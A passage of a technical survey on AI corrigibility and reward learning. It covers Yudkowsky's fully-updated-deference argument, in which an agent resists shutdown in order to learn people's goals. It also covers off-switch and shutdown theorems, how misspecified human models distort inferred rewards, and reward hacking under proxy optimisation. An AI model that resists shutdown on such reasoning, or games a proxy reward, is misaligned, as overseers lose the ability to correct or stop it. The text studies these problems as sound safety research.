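Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. An agent that defers because it is uncertain loses this reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

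Suppose an agent has two remaining theories of what people want and considers them equally likely. A compromise between them would score 40 out of 100, whichever is true. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue their goals without it and score 60. Shutdown is therefore better than the compromise, which is the original argument for deference. But the agent could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is true, and then score 100. Even if the study lowers the score by 5, the agent still scores 95, so it resists shutdown.

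Trying to block this option by making the agent believe that it cannot learn the true goal from people would also remove its reason to expect them to do better than its compromise. The agent expects people to achieve 60 only because it thinks their behaviour is suited to the true goal, and such behaviour would give clues to that goal.

The objection does not depend on misspecification. In the example, one of the two theories can be exactly right. People then get 95 instead of 60 by the true reward, so the agent was right to resist. But an agent whose class excludes the truth would make the same calculation and resist just as firmly, and with enough data it would become practically certain of a false candidate. If the data cannot single out the truth, the agent eventually acts on an average of the remaining candidates. Uncertainty about the reward therefore protects people while the agent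 has too little data, but more data removes that protection even when the other two causes of error remain.

The off-switch game avoids this problem by ending after one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. If the person answers the first proposal with a shutdown order, the robot learns only that this action is bad, so it stays on to propose the other. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" restores deference, but human error or a penalty for asking can remove it again. According to the essay, these robots mostly pause or ask for more information instead of carrying out the rejected plan, a much milder failure than the one Carey described.

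### Wider priors

Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero. He argued that if the model class left out the true reward but included one that would give people 99.9% of the achievable benefit when pursued, people would probably still do far better than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on something far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule would produce an agent that does the right thing, not one that accepts correction.

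A wider prior does help with the first problem. For example, the robot that thought its action was worth 1 or 2 could also give the true value, −5, a prior probability of 1%. If the person can press the switch several times before the robot decides, and each press counts as a separate noisy choice, the robot still narrowly prefers to act after one press but defers after two, when it values acting at about 0.01 and waiting at 0.73.

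Ensuring that the model class includes the true reward is much harder when nobody knows what that reward is. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and that the approximations needed in practice would bring back the errors. Computation has become less of an obstacle since then. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helped effectively in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, though even a set that large can lack the right one.

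An agent with a wider prior also needs a rule for updating it. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that almost all of the difficulty lies in this rule, because behaviour is evidence about preferences only under assumptions about how the two are related. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent can reject the true reward even if its prior gave that reward a positive probability.

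Extra uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of what its user wanted. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### A shutdown rule that ignores the inferred reward

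Carey suggested a small module, simple enough to verify, that shuts the system down on command regardless of what the rest of the system has inferred. The system must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. These conditions must hold even when the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

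A shutdown module is easy to add, but *utility indifference* points out that an agent that learns to modify itself would remove one that conflicted with its goals. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that an agent meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get them to, even when it must sacrifice something to do so. To avoid this, a designer has to give up at least one of those conditions.

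*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a safety reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies the agent's goal. Its method works for any goal, whereas the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to maximise the person's reward.

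Such a rule protects people when the reward model is wrong, but it also applies when the model is right and the person is mistaken. The robot then loses the gains that Milli and colleagues found from ignoring bad orders. The self-driving car would have to stop when the toddler pressed the button, unless its designers added another rule about who may press it.

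## How far a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred reward (2018–2024)

A shutdown rule that ignores the inferred reward limits the damage when that reward is wrong, and how much people would have to rely on such a rule depends on how wrong inferred rewards tend to be. Several theorists have studied one source of error, a wrong model of human behaviour, in settings where the true reward is among the learner's candidates. Some found that a tiny mistake in the model can reverse the inferred reward, while others found that the error in the inferred reward stays proportional to the mistake. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the theorists measure the distance between two rewards.

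### Splitting behaviour into wishes and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) start by assuming nothing about how people choose. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

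Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. This result formalises Christiano's informal argument that an accurate model of behaviour cannot separate wishes from mistakes. Watching the person in more environments helped with the locked door, but it does not necessarily help here, since a planner can be chosen to match whatever the person does in each of them.

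Suppose the courier from earlier always takes the fast route by day and the quiet one at night. Besides the true explanation, these four fit perfectly:

| Reward | Planner | What the courier would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Ignores the reward and outputs the observed choices | Wants nothing and follows a routine |
| 1 for each choice the courier makes, 0 for the rest | Takes the highest immediate reward | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
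| −1 for each choice the courier makes, 0 for the rest | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Hates everything they do |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | The true planner, reversing the sign of its input | Wants slow, noisy routes and reliably fails to get them |

An agent that accepts the first explanation has no reason to help the courier, and one that accepts the second can never correct a mistake. Accepting either of the last two would make the agent work against the courier.

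### Why simplicity does not pick out the right split

Machine learning usually deals with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Take the shortest program for the true pair. A few more lines make it run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy, and then wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input. So

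$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always outputs $\pi$ and $c$ is the length of the extra lines. The same argument works for the second and third rows of the table. The reversed pair needs only two sign changes, so its complexity is within a small constant of the true pair's.

The proof depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the true pair has a one-character name. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, in which the extra lines are short. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because a planner that ignores its input runs about as fast as the policy itself.

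Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the true pair is much more complex than the first three. They cite experiments in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to contain many such details. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, since a short program might generate all of them. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is still a problem, because a preference for simplicity can't distinguish it from the true pair, however simple the true pair is.

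People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and a learner would need some of them too.

Evidence about the person's internal reasoning might also help. In one of their examples, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only one unlikely hand would beat it. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has that hand. These motives are opposites, but each fits only one of the calculations. Seeing which calculation Alice made would therefore reveal her motive, provided the observer knew what the quantities in it stood for.

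### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner has to assume in practice. They replaced the fixed behavioural model with a neural network that learns how the person plans. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This still permits the reversed pair, in which the reward is negated and the planner minimises it, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

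The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 by 14 grids. Some were optimal, and others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for 12 in all. The learner was given 8,000 policies. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward an agent earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

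| Learner's planner | Average of 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns jointly with the rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
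| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning for an optimal agent | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the demonstrator's planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But for an optimal demonstrator, replacing the exact planner with a neural network lowered the score by about ten percentage points, and Shah and colleagues concluded that such losses outweighed the benefit of learning biases. When biased demonstrators had no noise, the exact planner scored 87.5% for the short-sighted one and at least 96% for the rest, even though its model was wrong for all of them. An agent in these grids can stay on the best square once it finds it, so many errors about the rest of the reward did no harm. When demonstrators were noisy, however, a learner that expected perfect choices could lose nearly all of the reward.

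The learner in the fifth row made no normative assumption. When the demonstrator was optimal and the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started near optimal. However, the reward it inferred was almost useless to any planner except its own.

All the demonstrators were simulated. The assumption that they plan the same way in every task is strong, and Shah and colleagues note that real people's biases may differ between tasks.

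### When a wrong model is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave exact conditions for which errors in a behavioural model matter. They treat a behavioural model, including its assumed discount factor and transition probabilities, as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes $f$, but the person behaves according to $g$. With unlimited data, the learner observes $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and returns some $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$.

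The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if, for all rewards,

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2,$$

where $\equiv$ means that the rewards are equivalent. The definition also requires that $f$ differs from $g$, that $f$ leads to an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that $f$ can explain every policy that $g$ produces. Because of the last condition, every failure in this framework comes with a perfect fit to the data.

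Skalse and Abate used two definitions of equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent under the first if they have the same optimal policies, and under the second if they rank all policies in the same order. The second is stricter, and they proved that it holds exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant.

They also found a general test. Provided that $f$ works when it is correct, it is robust to $g$ exactly when a person with any reward $R$ behaves as $f$ predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. This gave the following results for the three standard models:

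| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

Boltzmann rationality is the model most robust to errors about how the human behaves. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a person takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ correctly infers that the first action is best, by a margin of $\log 18 \approx 2.9$, but wrongly infers that the other two are equally good.

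The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, because the complete set of optimal actions in each state corresponds to exactly one equivalence class of reward functions. If the person's behaviour differs from what the model predicts, the learner infers a reward from a different class.

Maximum causal entropy, the entropy model from the discussion of identifiability, assigns value to future freedom of choice. Suppose a person chooses between a cafe with one dish worth 0.9 and a cafe with ten dishes worth 1 each. A Boltzmann person with $\beta = 1$ compares the cafes only by their best dish and chooses the larger one 52.5% of the time. For a learner that assumes the entropy model with a weight of 1, the choice of ten dishes adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to that cafe's appeal. Because the person goes there only slightly more often, the learner infers that each of the ten dishes is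 worth 2.2 less than the single one, and an agent that used this reward would go to the worse, one-dish cafe.

None of the standard models of human behaviour is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in environments where actions make no difference. Skalse and Abate proved this for any model that potential shaping and redistribution leave unchanged, which covers most natural ones. They found the discounting result surprising because researchers often pick the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. But the result concerned exact equivalence, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar ranking of policies.

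### How small a mistake can reverse the reward

Measuring how far a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred reward requires a distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, rejected the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. That distance can be large between rewards that lead to the same decisions, such as a large reward and its double, and small between rewards that lead to opposite decisions, such as a tiny reward and its negative.

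They used a STARC distance instead. For each reward, take the smallest of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, and scale the result to length 1. If $s(R)$ is the outcome, the distance is

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert_2.$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. A small distance also limits regret, because a policy that is better under one reward cannot be much worse under the other, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

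A model is $\varepsilon$-robust if the learned reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. For the Boltzmann and entropy models, this holds exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the person's own. This condition is hard to check, so Skalse and Abate worked out three special cases.

In the first, the person's policy is always within some small distance of the one the model predicts. No continuous behavioural model guarantees an error below 1, however small the distance. Suppose two answers have rewards of 10.01 and 9.99. A Boltzmann person with $\beta = 1$ picks the first 50.5% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, the rate is 49.5%, so a change of one percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. Excluding small rewards does not help, because both rewards are large and only their difference is small.

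Someone this close to indifference loses only 0.02 from the wrong answer, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The STARC distance treats this as a complete failure because it measures the loss relative to the largest possible loss in the problem, which is also 0.02.

The second case is a wrong discount factor. For any model that shaping leaves unchanged, Skalse and Abate proved that no bound below 0.5 is possible, however close the assumed factor is to the real one. If a person can pay 95.5 now to receive 100 at the next step and has a discount factor of 0.95, the offer is worth $-95.5 + 95 = -0.5$, so a Boltzmann-rational person accepts it 38% of the time. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.96 also infers a value of −0.5, but at 0.96 the true reward makes the offer worth $-95.5 + 96 = 0.5$. If the agent should correct the person's extra impatience as a bias, it should accept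 the offer, but the learned reward makes it refuse.

A small error in the discount factor matters here because a large loss and a large gain nearly cancel. The proof uses reward shaping to create such cases, with rewards as large as necessary, in any environment where actions make a difference.

The third case, wrong transition probabilities, gives the same result. In an example based on theirs, a person walks on a slippery grid, where each move goes straight ahead or diagonally to either side, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right, including diagonals, and −1 for any to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for movements to the left. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. Without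 slipping, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that wrongly believes there is no slipping cannot tell which reward the person has.

These theorems cover the worst case, so a single pair of rewards can make a model count as non-robust even if the learner would do well with almost every other reward. They rule out a guarantee but don't show how often an inference goes wrong.

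### An adversarial case and a linear bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They represent the reward with parameters $\theta$. They measure the learner's error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$, and the behavioural model's error by the KL divergence between the distributions of the person's actual and predicted choices.

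Their first theorem nevertheless shows that a model can be almost right and still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite data set, there is a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In one example, an action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. High actions are better when $\theta$ is near 1, and low actions are better when it is near 0. The learner models the person as Boltzmann-rational. This is correct except when $\theta$ is below 0.001, where the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval around one particular action. If that action is 1 and the data contain no other action, the learner infers that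 $\theta$ is about 1 when it is really about 0.

The construction works only if the person's quirk falls exactly where the data are. The observed action is the person's single most likely one, as the theorem requires, but if the interval has a width of $10^{-12}$, the person chooses an action from it less than once in a thousand times. The problem would disappear with more typical data, so Hong and colleagues considered such a case unlikely in practice.

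Their second theorem assumes that only one setting of the parameters fits best and that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each probability curves downwards as the parameters change, at a rate of at least $c$. The expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert_2^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big],$$

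where $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average is over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner's average loss is a constant plus the divergence, as in any maximum-likelihood fit. The loss at the true parameters therefore exceeds its minimum by at most the divergence on the right-hand side. Log-concavity makes the loss rise by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the minimum, which limits how far the true parameters can be from that minimum.

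Log-concavity roughly means that if an action becomes less likely to be chosen as a parameter rises, it does not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where this fails, because going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

They also bounded the divergence itself for two biases. If the person's discount factor $\gamma^*$ differs from the assumed $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

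$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. There is a similar bound for false beliefs about transitions. Both shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. For the offer of 100 at the next step, this one allows a divergence of 2,000 nats, and the actual divergence is about 0.12.

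### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Because these bounds are so loose, experiments are better evidence of what to expect. Hong and colleagues first used three 8 by 4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of going astray and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the simulated people and the learner's model of them.

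The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner inferred the pad's position from 10,000 observations, with 32 candidate positions. The simulated players either misjudged the effect of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls, and tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled data and gave the learner a series of behavioural models, from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The inferred position improved steadily as the model came closer to the human policy, and no small error in the model produced a very bad inference. In 2021, Chan and colleagues ran experiments with biases from the psychology literature. According to Skalse and Abate, they found that wrong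 models can cause large errors, but that these errors also shrink as the models improve.

The experiments of Hong and colleagues were easy in one respect, because the learner had to infer only one number in each. A learner that knows everything about a reward except the position of a landing pad cannot infer a shaped or redistributed version of that reward. The models in the human experiment also improved by moving straight towards the human policy, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias in a model may leave others in place.

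### The same error on two scales

The offer of 100 at the next step shows why the two groups disagree. Suppose the learner knows the cost, 95.5, and has to infer only the later payment. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.96 when the person's is 0.95, it infers a payment of 98.96. Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared error, is about 1.09, and their theorem, with $c \approx 0.217$ over this range, allows at most 1.13. The estimate is about 1% too low, but it makes a good offer look bad. Since accepting or refusing is the only decision, the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the largest possible.

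Skalse and Abate object that closeness in parameters is a poor guide to whether an agent can safely optimise a reward. The objection is fair if the agent will face finely balanced decisions like this one. If most offers are worth far more or far less than 95.5, a 1% error hardly matters. Hong and colleagues compared parameters to avoid assuming a particular test environment, and they acknowledged that some environments amplify small differences.

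Hong and colleagues also disagree with Skalse and Abate about identifiability. If the learner has to infer both the cost and the payment, every pair in which the cost exceeds 0.96 times the payment by 0.5 fits equally well, and some of these pairs are far from the truth. Strong log-concavity rules this out. If two rewards gave the same choice probabilities, a reward halfway between them would have to make every action more likely, but the probabilities must add up to 1. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate problem, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems on discounting and transitions depend on it.

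Skalse and Abate suggest that a smaller set of candidate rewards might avoid their negative results. If no reward could exceed 1, for example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of a payment at the next step by at most 0.01, which would reverse only choices between nearly equal options. But the set would then exclude any true reward that included a cost of 95.5 and a payment of 100, so the learner would be more robust to a wrong behavioural model but might have a reward class that lacks the true reward.

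## What happens when an almost correct reward is maximised (2020–2026)

A wrong reward causes harm only when an agent acts on it. The loss depends on how hard the agent maximises the reward and on where the reward is wrong.

The easiest case is a learned reward that is wrong by at most $\zeta$ for every option. An agent that picks the option with the highest learned reward loses at most $2\zeta$ of true reward, because the learned reward can overrate the chosen option by $\zeta$ and underrate the best one by $\zeta$. Hong and colleagues (2026) defined misspecification as this worst-case error and proved guarantees for learners that know $\zeta$ and whose objective includes a KL penalty. In a one-step problem, suppose an agent maximises the learned reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. Its true reward minus the same penalty is then at most $\zeta^2/(2\lambda)$ below the best possible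 value. With $\zeta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, this bound is 0.001.

A learner usually has no such bound, because it has data on only some of the options. Most of the theorems below concern errors that are small or absent in the data but large for the options that maximisation selects.

### Attributes missing from the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxy rewards that leave out some of what people care about. The state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people are better off when any of them rises, but the proxy reward depends on fewer than $L$ of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are fully used, an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the agent settles on a final state, it will have pushed every omitted attribute to its minimum, since otherwise it could take resources from that attribute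 and use them to increase the proxy reward.

Suppose a courier firm divides a budget of 2 between speed $s$ and quiet $q$, where a negative $q$ means more noise than some reference level. The true value is $(1 - e^{-s}) + (1 - e^{-q})$, so both attributes have diminishing returns. An agent that maximises speed alone moves down this table.

| Speed | Quiet | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
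| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −5.4 |
| 6 | −4 | −52.6 |

The proxy is useful at first because the firm had neglected speed. Later, each extra unit of speed is worth almost nothing and adds more and more noise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy ends this way. For any utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Maximising any incomplete proxy then eventually lowers utility to $u$ or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition usually holds when further gains in an attribute add less utility or require larger sacrifices of other attributes. It fails if, for example, people value speed at a constant rate of 2 and quiet at a constant rate of 1, because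 trading quiet for speed is then always worthwhile. A floor on the omitted attribute also limits the damage.

They also proved that some changes to the set-up prevent the loss. If the agent keeps all omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy agrees with true utility on every state the agent can reach. Alternatively, people can regularly replace the proxy with one that covers the attributes they currently care about most. This brings steady improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. People must also remain able to change the proxy, which brings back the problem of an agent that resists correction. If the agent does waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

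### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The result on omitted attributes depends on a resource limit, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe in any finite Markov decision process. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. An agent that improves its proxy score by switching between them then loses true reward.

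In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot's choices are deterministic. It sometimes gives the same score to plans of different true value, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

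This safety disappears if the robot can act randomly. Suppose it cleans the attic and bedroom 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Its expected score is 1.8 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 1 under the proxy reward but 2 under the true one, so the two rewards disagree about which behaviour is better.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards always disagree about which of some two policies is better, unless the rewards rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The simplest version of the argument lets the agent pick a policy by chance at the start and stick to it. Suppose the two rewards never disagree and neither treats all policies as equal. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies improve under both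 rewards as the best policy becomes more likely to be picked. Under each reward, any other policy is exactly as good as one of these mixtures. If that mixture differed between the rewards, a mixture between the two would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. So each policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which means the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

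The theorem still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning the set of all policies within some small distance of the best proxy score. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither treats all the policies as equal nor copies the true ranking.

This is weak evidence of actual harm, because two policies that the rewards rank differently may differ by a trivial amount, and training may never reach them. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which are mostly harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking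 in five of nine settings. They conclude that people should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

A hackable proxy can still be useful if the agent stops optimising it in time. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a geometric account of when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a region with flat sides. A policy's value is a linear function of its position in that region, so each reward corresponds to a direction.

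Suppose the proxy's direction is 40 degrees away from the true reward's, a STARC distance of about 0.34. In the middle of the region, a step along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, by $\cos 40° \approx 0.77$ times as much if both rewards have the same scale. When the agent reaches a side of the region, it has to slide along that side. Sliding still raises the proxy, but the new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls.

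An agent that knows only that the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$ can stop as soon as its direction of travel is more than $90° - \theta$ from the proxy's. With $\theta = 40°$, it would stop at a side that turns it by 60 degrees. Moving along that side would lose 0.17 of true reward per unit of movement if the true reward lies 40 degrees from the proxy in the direction opposite the turn (100 degrees off), but would gain 0.94 if it lies 40 degrees from the proxy in the same direction as the turn (20 degrees off). Early stopping therefore avoids the loss but sometimes gives up most of the available gain. It also needs a bound on the angle, which a learner cannot get from the proxy alone.

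### Low average error

Reward models are evaluated by their average error on data like their training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover everything. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a learner to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

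Both halves are easy to see in a one-step problem. If the rarest option makes up a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the errors on the chosen and best options add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$, and the regret is also at most $\varepsilon/p$. With 1,000 equally common options, an average error of 0.0001 limits the regret to 0.1. A language model has so many possible answers that $p$ is too small for any achievable $\varepsilon$ to give a useful limit.

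Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist under a KL penalty. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model gets right. One answer in a million is harmful, with a true reward of 0, but the model scores it at 1.5. The model's average error over these answers is 0.0000015. Under a penalty with weight $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$, because the model scores harmful answers 1 higher than ordinary ones. With the same average error, about 2% of answers become harmful when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 99.8% when $\lambda = 0.05$.

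The guarantee that holds when the worst error is small does not apply here, because the error on the harmful answer is 1.5. Large errors on rare answers matter most when an agent can find those answers and give them often.

### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the outcome can depend on how often very large errors occur. The paper writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

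Suppose $V$ follows a standard normal distribution and $X$ is independent of it. If $X$ is also standard normal, the two parts contribute equally to a high proxy score on average, so the expected true value is half the score. Suppose instead that $X$ follows a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. The table gives an option's expected true value for a given proxy score.

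| Proxy score | Normal error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

If the true value and the error are both normally distributed, a score of 20 most likely comes from a true value of 10 and an error of 10, even though each is almost impossible on its own. If the error instead follows a Cauchy distribution, an error of 20 is rare but far more likely than a large true value, so a score of 20 is evidence of a large error and almost no evidence of a high true value. The proxy still helps at moderate scores, so the last column rises before it falls, much like the overoptimization curves that researchers have measured in language models.

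Kwa and colleagues proved general results for an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of the true value, heavy-tailed, and much heavier-tailed than the true value, then raising the threshold eventually returns the expected true value to the average it had with no threshold. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

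### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty, which keeps the agent close to the reference policy, works well against this problem when the errors are normal. The best policy then raises the average true value and the average error by $1/\lambda$ each, with a divergence of $1/\lambda^2$ nats from the reference policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average true value rises by 10. Weakening the penalty always increases the true value, and Kwa and colleagues proved that this holds more generally for light-tailed, independent errors when the true value has no upper limit.

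When the proxy's error has heavy tails, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces an answer with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t \geq 1$. A policy that behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and picks an answer with an error above 1,000 the other 1% raises the average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead picks an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is again about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The true value does not rise in either case, because these answers are no better than average.

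The same method works for a gain of 1,500 or any other number, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however large $\lambda$ is. The agent's behaviour then depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence will grow, in which case the true value may still rise. They expect worse results if the designer holds the divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do. An agent whose divergence is limited gains more proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

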